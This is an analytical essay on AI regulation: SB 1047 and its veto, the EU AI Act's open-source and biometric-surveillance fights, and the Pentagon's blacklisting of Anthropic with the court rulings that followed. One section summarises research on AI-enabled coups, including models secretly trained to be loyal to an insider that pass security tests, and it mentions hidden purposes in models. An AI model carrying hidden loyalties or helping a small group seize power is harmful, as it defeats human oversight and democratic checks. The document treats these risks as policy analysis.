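EFF's best criticisms in March were about undefined terms. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested, but it did not define "sustained" or "unsafe." The final text dropped that phrase and required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. EFF also asked who would decide whether other threats were of "comparable severity" to those listed. The final text kept those words without specifying who would decide.

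EFF overstated the criminal penalties. It warned that developers could be punished if their safety determinations proved wrong, but perjury requires knowingly lying. Even Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that California law requires perjury to be wilful. The fear was still understandable, since company officers would have had to swear to predictions about technology that nobody fully understood. Removing the perjury penalty in August ended the dispute.

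The joint letter objected that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as something short of full or practical certainty. The sponsors' summary correctly called the replacement, "reasonable care", an "extremely common legal standard". Courts have applied it to drivers and doctors for generations, but they had never applied it to a frontier model, so developers would still have had to guess what it required. The final bill helped a little by listing relevant considerations, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models. That comparison might have counted against a non-profit that published its weights if the other developers all kept theirs on their own servers.

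Mozilla and its co-signatories also expected startups and universities to pass the compute threshold soon, and wanted clear rules for updating it. They gave too little weight to the $100 million minimum training cost, which gets harder to reach as computing gets cheaper. The committee's June amendments had also required the regulator to revise the compute thresholds every year based on scientific evidence. After the bill passed, Mozilla still objected that the board had no statutory requirements for updating thresholds "as AI proves safe". The final text had largely met this objection, because it required the thresholds to apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm and to take account of the open-source community's views.

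The groups had also called the bill's definition of an open-source model too narrow, because many developers attach conditions to their releases. The final text did not define open-source AI.

EFF's privacy objection was less successful. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, record their payment details and IP addresses, and keep the records for seven years. According to the sponsors' summary, providers would not have to give the attorney general the customer records themselves, but the bill called for "appropriate records of actions taken under this section", which might well include them. The final bill let operators collect a company's contact details instead of an individual's. But it also required operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing and did not specify when they should do so, which was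 close to what EFF had warned about in March.

### A small group and an open model

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for about $280 million, and publishes the weights. Five researchers then spend $200,000 fine-tuning it to summarise medical notes in Portuguese. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly 0.5 per cent of the fine-tuning threshold.

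The final bill imposes no duties on the researchers. They need no protocol, audit, statement of compliance or off switch, even if their training happens to weaken the model's safeguards. Ordinary law still applies, so a hospital that relied on a carelessly tested summary could sue them for negligence. Their cloud provider would have no reason to run the identity checks for a job this small.

Most of the company's duties under SB 1047 come before the researchers receive the model. The company must test what the model could do after fine-tuning and conclude that releasing it carries no unreasonable risk. Every year that the model remains available, the company must review its safeguards, undergo an audit and send the attorney general a statement of compliance. It does not have to monitor the researchers or disable their copy.

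Suppose a criminal uses the researchers' version to attack a power grid and causes $600 million in damage. The attorney general could sue the company but would have to show that it had broken the law, for example by failing to take reasonable care. If the company had skipped the tests, a first fine could reach $28 million, in addition to damages. If it had tested properly and the attack depended on a skill that later training had added, it would have a strong defence.

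The company might also have a more technical defence. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum to the definition of a derivative as well as the definition of a covered model. Read literally, the definition of a derivative then included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the researchers' version. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a judge might well have rejected the argument, because the rules on testing still covered fine-tuning and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally. But lawyers were already having trouble with the definition. The legal blog Inside Global Tech took it to cover fine-tuning with *at least* 3 × 10²⁵ operations, when that figure was actually an upper limit.

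### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to Senator Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate approved the final version on 29 August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and compute. Smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

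Newsom's reasons for the veto are hard to reconcile. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a broader law, which open-source developers would have liked even less. His complaint about basic functions was also misleading, because the bill imposed duties on the developer once for the whole model, and none on a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions. His message never mentioned open source, so the veto is poor evidence that the openness groups had persuaded him, although his interest in how people use a system resembles the AI Alliance's request to regulate applications.

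Timing explains some of the opposition. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had written less than two weeks before the 19 August version, and the Assembly voted six days after the 22 August version. A volunteer group could hardly have analysed the new text, consulted its members and negotiated further in that time. The perjury penalty, which EFF had criticised in March, stayed in the bill until August and dominated the debate all summer.

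More time would probably not have persuaded everyone. Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but still asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source. EFF and the AI Alliance had each wanted a different kind of bill from the start.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts. The group reported before the Legislature's final votes on SB 53, which passed the following year. Senator Wiener's office described the bill as enacting the group's recommendations.

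## Open-source and digital-rights campaigns over the EU AI Act

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the EU had enacted a law that puts duties on developers of large models. Two European campaigns had tried to shape it. Open-source developers wanted to keep publishing models without having to hire compliance staff, and digital-rights groups wanted to stop police and companies from using AI to watch people. Both disputes peaked in December 2023, when negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments met behind closed doors for about 36 hours.

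The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated only systems, mainly those with high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. EU governments and the Parliament then added their own rules for general-purpose AI. The Parliament's version of June 2023 had the most detailed rules, in an Article 28b on "foundation models", which are large models that other developers adapt to many tasks.

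### What open-source developers asked for

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training datasets and models, made an early appeal in April 2023 with *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. Its supporters included a European network of AI laboratories and an association of more than 400 German AI companies. LAION asked for rules proportionate to risk, public supercomputers, and exemptions, "where appropriate", from rules meant for closed models sold as a service. It also wanted the highest-risk systems tested in a closed environment "with robust security controls". This was a notable concession from a group that favours openness, although LAION did not say whether such systems should be published after testing.

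In July, LAION joined GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and the think tank Open Future in a more precise paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They objected that Article 28b was written as if every developer were a company with staff and a finished product. It required a quality management system, which a volunteer project lacks the lawyers and money to run. It also required developers to log the resources they used, although volunteers usually train on other people's computers, and to keep documents for ten years, although EleutherAI itself had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal status.

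The coalition wanted the EU to treat open-source AI the way it was treating ordinary open-source software. Drafts of two other EU laws, on cybersecurity and product liability, exempted people who shared code without selling it and put the duties on whoever built the code into a product.

The coalition proposed basic duties for every foundation model on the market, not a blanket exemption. These duties covered transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which the EU's new AI Office would set and review. The paper is less clear about outside experts. It objects to the cost of independent auditors, but its basic duties include the clause that mentions them.

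### Mistral and the three governments

Mistral, a French company that had published open-weight models, asked for much more. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying, Mistral was months old and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. It told them to regulate only the applications of models, the same position Andrew Ng took on California.

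In November the French, German and Italian governments took much the same view. They proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported that developers would publish a technical data sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Binding law would cover only AI systems, not the models themselves.

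The Parliament rejected the proposal, and Axel Voss, one of its German members, said "we cannot accept" it. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law. Verfassungsblog (2023) quoted their letter with approval and also objected that nobody outside a company would check whether it had kept its promises.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying largely worked, because negotiators deleted most of the duties the Parliament had proposed and reserved the heavier ones for models above a compute threshold that, by its account, only GPT-4 then reached. That conclusion is fair up to a point, but the three governments had asked for no binding rules on models and no penalties at first, and the Act has both binding rules and fines for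 breaking them. The result is closer to the coalition's two tiers than to the governments' plan.

Mistral's later conduct shows why legislators should distinguish between the two. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and it kept the weights of its new flagship model private. Green members of the Parliament asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory presents such lobbying as a suspicion, and the timing alone does not prove it.

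### What the coalition got

| Request in the July 2023 paper | Final Act and guidelines |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | An explanatory recital describes open-source components, but no article defines the term |
| Sharing in a public repository should trigger no duties | The repository's host is not responsible, but uploading a general-purpose model can count as placing it on the market |
| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Commission set up an AI Office |
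| A research exemption that allows limited real-world testing | Research is exempt, but real-world testing is not |
| Basic duties for all models, heavier ones above a threshold | Two tiers, with the line at 10²⁵ FLOP |

The outcome of the second request favoured GitHub and Hugging Face as hosts. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission says that a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository is the provider and therefore has the legal duties. The uploader may still avoid these duties, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist has a good argument that this condition isn't met, but a university laboratory with industrial sponsors has a weaker one. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that scientists who publish their models alongside papers could be liable despite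 the research exemption.

### Two exemptions for open source

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, according to the legal text reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website. Article 5 contains the Act's bans, and Article 50 requires, for example, that people know when they are talking to a chatbot.

*The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the open-source exception in Article 2(12) "surprisingly limited". The exception may matter even less than that suggests, because the Act puts few duties on low-risk systems such as spam filters, whatever their licence. It mostly frees developers from rules that would hardly have affected them.

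Article 53(2) does more, exempting providers of qualifying open models from having to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare it for companies that build on the models. Such providers also do not need to appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. In July 2023 the coalition had been willing to accept technical documentation as a basic duty, so open developers got more on this point than they had asked for.

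The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Recital 104* officially justifies these duties on the grounds that an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used. The Open Source Initiative and its critics disagreed over this same lack of disclosure, which the EU law slightly reduces.

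To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer need not publish the training data, so the legal test is much easier to meet than the Open Source AI Definition. It is stricter about money, because the guidelines exclude models that the developer monetises, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes. They also exclude licences that allow only research, or that require a separate agreement once a user grows past a certain size. Meta's Llama licence, for example, requires one from companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

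### Why the exemption stops at 10²⁵ FLOP

None of this relief applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread across the EU. These are usually models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Article 53(2) excuses developers from documentation because publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information. That reasoning does not apply to safety testing. Anyone can download a model and inspect its architecture, but they cannot know whether it can help with a cyberattack until somebody tests it. Recital 104 makes roughly this point, stating that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a developer from the Act's obligations.

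A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to win that argument, because the guidelines treat measures that reduce a risk as part of complying with the law, not as evidence that the risk was never there. This rule is especially relevant to open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards, though views may differ on whether it suits them.

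The Act allows developers to publish the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but they must show that they have dealt with the risks of doing so. Developers have fewer ways to show this when they cannot recall a model. The practical effect could resemble that of California's SB 1047, though the EU has no rule as blunt as that bill's ban on releases with an "unreasonable risk".

The threshold may also change. The Act requires the Commission to update it when technology makes that necessary, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says it is under review. A higher threshold would exempt more open models. However, the Commission's guidance on AI agents says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold. An open model trained with compute below the threshold but good at running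 programs by itself could therefore lose its exemption.

### People who modify a model

The Commission normally treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. SB 1047 instead set a fixed compute threshold for when a fine-tuner became responsible.

The five researchers in the California example, who adapted a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to summarise medical notes in Portuguese, would be far below this threshold. A third of the original compute is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they used 1.4 × 10²³, or 0.2% of that. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, it would have to meet the full set of safety duties and notify the Commission.

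The Commission sensibly chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But the rule works poorly where the original developer keeps its compute secret. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For the model in the example, this would lower the limit to a twentieth of its proper value, so a modifier could exceed it only because the original developer kept its compute secret.

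A similar problem arises when a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence and a European company builds the model into a product anyway. The company then becomes the provider of the whole model, but a small firm could hardly test a frontier model that it had no part in training.

The rule also shares SB 1047's main weakness, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of its training compute. The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, since the fraction is only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards meets that test, but would then have to identify the person who removed them.

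### The campaign against biometric surveillance

EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International and many smaller groups had different demands. They objected to governments and companies using AI to identify and sort people and predict their behaviour, above all with biometrics (measurements of the face or body). EDRi had been running its Reclaim Your Face campaign since 2020. In October 2023 Access Now's *European Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections*, an open letter from a group of organisations, urged the Parliament's two lead negotiators to regulate AI in law enforcement, migration and national security.

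They started from a strong position, because in June the Parliament had voted for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public. Much of their programme survived in Article 5. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) lists the prohibited practices, which include social scoring, some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and facial recognition databases built by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The bans have applied since February 2025, with no exemption for open-source software.

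The negotiators' deal left police with more power than the campaigners wanted. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* notes that the deal departed from the Parliament's position. The deal allowed police to use live facial recognition in three situations. One is searching for missing people and the victims of certain crimes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page lists the other two: preventing an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and finding someone suspected of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

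Suppose police want to find an armed robber who may pass through a railway station. They need both a national law that permits the search and approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and get approval within 24 hours. The rules are fairly strict about whom the police may look for, but the cameras still compare everyone who walks past with the suspect's photograph. Cameras that can recognise faces must also be in place before the robbery happens, and a later government could use them to identify people at a demonstration. After the December deal, Amnesty argued that the EU had set a damaging global precedent by not banning the technology outright.

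Defenders of the exceptions can reply that a judge has to approve each use and that few people would want the police to ignore a kidnapped child's face. That is a reasonable defence of live searches, but it is less helpful for recordings, because police who film the station and search the footage the next day are outside this ban, and only the rules for high-risk systems apply.

Other bans have similar gaps. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not border posts or police interviews. The ban on using biometrics to sort people by inferred race, politics or sexual orientation does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", according to the European Union's *Article 5* (2024). These are large omissions for digital-rights groups, because the police are among the users they worry about most. Still, member states may adopt stricter rules,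 and live recognition stays illegal in any country that has not passed a law to allow it, so campaigners can lobby again in each national parliament.

### The national-security exclusion

The digital-rights groups' biggest defeat is Article 2(3), which exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes from the Act. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) reports that France, supported by Italy and Sweden, led the effort to widen this exemption to include AI surveillance in public places. France also pushed for lighter rules on models in the same negotiation, which helped the open-source campaign, while its position on surveillance hurt the digital-rights campaign.

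Because of the word "exclusively", a police force that uses a program for ordinary crime still has to follow the Act, even if an intelligence agency uses the same program. But governments have a lot of say in what counts as national security. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Gotham, a data-analysis platform from the American company Palantir, which Europol, French intelligence and some German state police forces use. When an agency invokes national security, the Act does not apply to what it does with the platform.

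California's SB 53 has a comparable hole for lawful federal activity. Both legislatures regulated AI companies more readily than they regulated the state.

### Where AI safety advocates stood

Safety advocates mainly cared about the rules for models. The Future of Life Institute had been asking the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, so it was bound to oppose Mistral and the three governments. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, criticising Cédric O for lobbying on the policy area he had overseen as a minister. Advocates had much less to object to in the coalition's paper, since its two tiers would have put the heaviest duties on the models that worried them most.

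Corporate Europe Observatory, which is not a safety group, also attacked the lobbying that Tegmark criticized, because negotiators had removed checks on fundamental rights from the rules for models. They shared an opponent but seem to have worked separately. There is even less evidence that safety advocates joined the fight over facial recognition. They lost little by staying out, but they missed a chance to earn some trust from groups whose support would be useful later.

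The final Act gives both AI safety and digital-rights groups provisions to defend. CSIS found that American state bills define catastrophe by high numbers of deaths or high costs, while the EU's approach also includes large-scale manipulation and rights violations. A developer in Europe might have to examine, under the same legal heading, whether its model helps with a cyberattack and whether it enables discrimination.

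Groups still disagree over priorities, even though their concerns share a heading. The Centre for Future Generations cites, but does not prove, reports that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, has a strong influence inside the AI Office. Critics fear that officials will concentrate on threats to human existence and neglect discrimination and surveillance. One organisation can hold both concerns, as the centre itself does. It has warned that openness can undermine safety, and it also calls the national-security exclusion a "blind spot".

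### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement

In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covered privacy law. EDRi and more than 100 other organisations condemned the wider package as a historic rollback of digital rights. The part on AI entered into force in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some of them.

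The delay hurts digital-rights groups more than openness groups. The negotiators refused to ban police searches of recorded footage or emotion recognition at borders, and classed these uses as high-risk instead. The safeguards meant to make up for the missing bans will now take effect at least 16 months late.

The groups did gain one prohibition. In March 2026 the Parliament backed a ban on "nudifier" systems, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent, after X users had made such images with the platform's Grok chatbot. The Act will ban AI-generated imagery of this kind, along with child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The Centre for Future Generations sees little prospect of progress on the issue of national security while the EU is trying to reduce regulation.

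The Omnibus did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Meta's largest Llama 3 model, have until August 2027 to comply. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warned that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

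The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the order cannot remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The Commission's strongest power is therefore least effective against the open models that safety advocates worry about, and most of its influence over an open release comes before publication.

Openness groups have moved from asking for exemptions to asking for support. Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and LAION signed a later letter from the Open Source Initiative, *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*, which presents open models as a way for Europe to depend less on foreign companies. LAION had made the same argument in 2023. The argument is politically useful because it appeals to governments that want their own AI industry, including the French government. But it does nothing for people identified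 by cameras in stations, since they are no freer if the recognition software is European and open source.

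## Opposition to state surveillance and concentrated power as common ground

Safety advocates mostly stayed out of Europe's fight over facial recognition. In the United States, a dispute over a military contract brought the AI safety and civil-liberties causes closer in 2026. Anthropic, which says it was founded to make AI safe, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. After the Pentagon punished the company, civil-liberties groups including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the libertarian Cato Institute supported it in court.

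### How AI makes surveillance cheap

Guariglia of EFF had told Congress that the work required to follow one person was a protection, but AI can do most of that work. In a brief filed in March with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT wrote that a model can process in moments a dataset that would have kept dozens of analysts busy for weeks or months. It can also combine different kinds of records, such as location trails, browsing histories and social media posts.

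One example is a purchased dataset that shows the movements of thousands of phones but not their owners' names. If a phone spends every night at one address and every weekday at one office, its owner probably lives at the first and works at the second. An analyst could work that out for a single phone in an afternoon, while a program could do it for all of them.

A rough calculation shows how far AI could cut the cost of surveillance. Suppose a security service wants a short profile of each of the 340 million people in the United States. At one working day per person, the job would take about 1.4 million analysts a full year. If a model read 50,000 tokens of records about each person at $2 per million tokens, it would cost $34 million. These inputs are guesses, but a large agency could afford even ten times that amount.

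The profiles would contain mistakes. If the model misjudged only 1% of people, 3.4 million profiles would be wrong, and checking every profile by hand would bring back the cost the model had saved. Guariglia's other main worry is that officials will approve a model's conclusions without checking them. The ACLU and CDT point to facial recognition, where police reliance on false matches has led to at least 12 known wrongful arrests in the United States.

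Agencies can buy much of the data they need. According to the ACLU and CDT, the Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from phones in the United States, and its staff could search the data with only internal approval. The company X-Mode paid app developers to include its tracking code, then sold the data to military customers. The apps included a popular one for Muslim prayer.

Buying data lets an agency avoid the courts. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to demand seven days of a person's location records from a phone company. Defence agencies argue that the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy. The main statute on stored communications dates from 1986 and restricts communications companies but not data brokers, so a broker can sell an agency information that a phone company could hand over only under a court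 order.

### What EFF asked Congress to change

Guariglia asked Congress to end these warrantless purchases by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, named after the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not. Guariglia thought the bill had become more urgent because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had set up a central marketplace where intelligence agencies could buy personal data.

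The bill would reduce the supply of data to agencies but would not limit what they do with the data they can still access. An agency could still run a model over public social media posts or records it already had.

He also asked for reform of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets the National Security Agency make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The ACLU and CDT say the program has nearly 300,000 targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. Many of these communications involve Americans who wrote to or called a target, and the FBI has searched them without a warrant for information about Americans. In 2024 Congress had renewed the power for only two years, which gave reformers another opportunity in 2026.

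Guariglia also worried about secrecy. When an agency uses a company's model, the company may treat the training data as a trade secret, and the agency may classify how it uses the model. A person the model wrongly flags as a threat may then have no way to find out what went wrong. He wanted Congress to write its own rules on classification instead of leaving them to the executive branch.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

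Some safety researchers have a similar worry about the use of force. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

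1. A political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
2. Someone inside an AI company trains models to be secretly loyal to them. The models pass security tests, and the armed forces come to depend on them.
3. A few people in a company or government get exclusive access to far superior abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, and use them before anyone else can respond.

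They want developers to enforce rules against such misuse, check models for secret loyalties and give several independent parties access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

This is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. An army cannot replace its soldiers with models that make serious mistakes, and Anthropic says Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Mass surveillance can use much less reliable models, because a government that wants to frighten its opponents can tolerate many false matches.

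EFF and the coup researchers both worry about losing the protection that comes from governments needing many people to carry out their orders. Guariglia stresses how much those people cost, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar stress that they can refuse. The two arguments support each other, since a leader who can identify every dissenter needs fewer loyal soldiers. But the coup researchers distrust the head of an AI company as much as they distrust a president, whereas EFF's testimony is mostly about the state.

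The ACLU and CDT had already used an argument from the AI safety side. They cited a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could produce a list of everyone who disagreed with the government.

### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, a version built for them, had looser rules than the commercial one and allowed some offensive hacking, but Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. It gave Anthropic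 a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei defended the surveillance restriction largely on grounds of rights, because he thought existing law had not been written for what AI could now do. He defended the weapons restriction on grounds of safety, because he thought Claude would make mistakes with grave consequences.

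Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

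Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. A day later, Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here".

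Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quoted her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban stood regardless, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The Pentagon had also acted under a second procurement law, which Anthropic had to challenge separately in the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court. In April that court refused to pause the designation while it considered the case.

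### What the court decided and left open

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

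The government argued that bargaining over a contract was not protected speech. The district court disagreed, because Anthropic had been publicly discussing how far the government should be allowed to use advanced AI. Officials' own statements made their motive easy to prove. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

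The memo had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws. This concern is similar to the coup researchers' worry about secret loyalties, and it is reasonable for any supplier, because tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden purpose. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, and it had no evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage.

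Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it, and that Hegseth had gone beyond the supply-chain law. Congress wrote that law to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It does not let the defence secretary stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

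The court ruled only on retaliation against Anthropic for what it had said about its limits on the use of Claude. It did not decide whether those limits are themselves protected speech or whether AI surveillance of Americans is legal. The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude for lawful reasons and choose a supplier with fewer objections.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling. The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled when Lin issued her decision.

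### Two briefs with different arguments

The ACLU and CDT filed their brief in the D.C. Circuit. FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) in Lin's court. No AI safety advocacy group signed either brief.

| | ACLU and CDT | FIRE et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | March 2026 | June 2026 |
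| Main argument | The law does not protect Americans from AI surveillance, so Anthropic's warnings matter to the public | Claude's safeguards are protected expression, and the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic's speech |
| Mass surveillance | Shares Anthropic's concern | Shares Anthropic's concern |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the brief's scope | Calls Anthropic's concerns about harm well founded |
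| Claims about AI reliability | Warns that surveillance tools can fail badly | Cites Anthropic's warning about errors in warfare |

Both groups therefore endorsed a modest safety claim, that governments should not use AI for jobs it cannot do reliably. Neither based its case on the larger claim that AI might cause mass deaths or escape human control. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies came closer to that claim in their own brief to Lin, where they warned that the Pentagon's actions could discourage debate about "catastrophic misuse".

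The ACLU and CDT spend most of their brief explaining why "all lawful uses" is a weak limit. They point out that the executive branch often decides in secret what is lawful. For years, the government interpreted a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation as covering nearly every domestic phone call. People who suspect an agency is spying on them also struggle to sue, because they usually cannot prove it, and the government can invoke state secrets if they come close. This is a case for a privacy law, which safety advocates could support without giving up any of their own proposals.

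The free-speech argument is riskier for AI safety advocates. FIRE and its co-signers argue that Anthropic expresses its values through Claude's training and safeguards, so the government cannot force the company to remove them. But a law that required a developer to add a safeguard would also change what its model says. FIRE and its co-signers also cite a law review article suggesting that a duty to train models on prescribed principles might be compelled speech, and X Corp. v. Bonta, which a developer could use against SB 53. A court might still treat a required safeguard against helping with bioweapons differently from a demand for a more "patriotic" model. Lin's narrower ruling avoided the risk that a sweeping free-speech victory would protect Anthropic this year but help a less careful company resist safety rules the next.

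### Why a company's contract is weak protection

EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the decision but said it did little about the larger problem. EFF wants Congress to write limits on government spying on Americans into law, rather than let a few powerful people set them in "closed-door contract negotiations".

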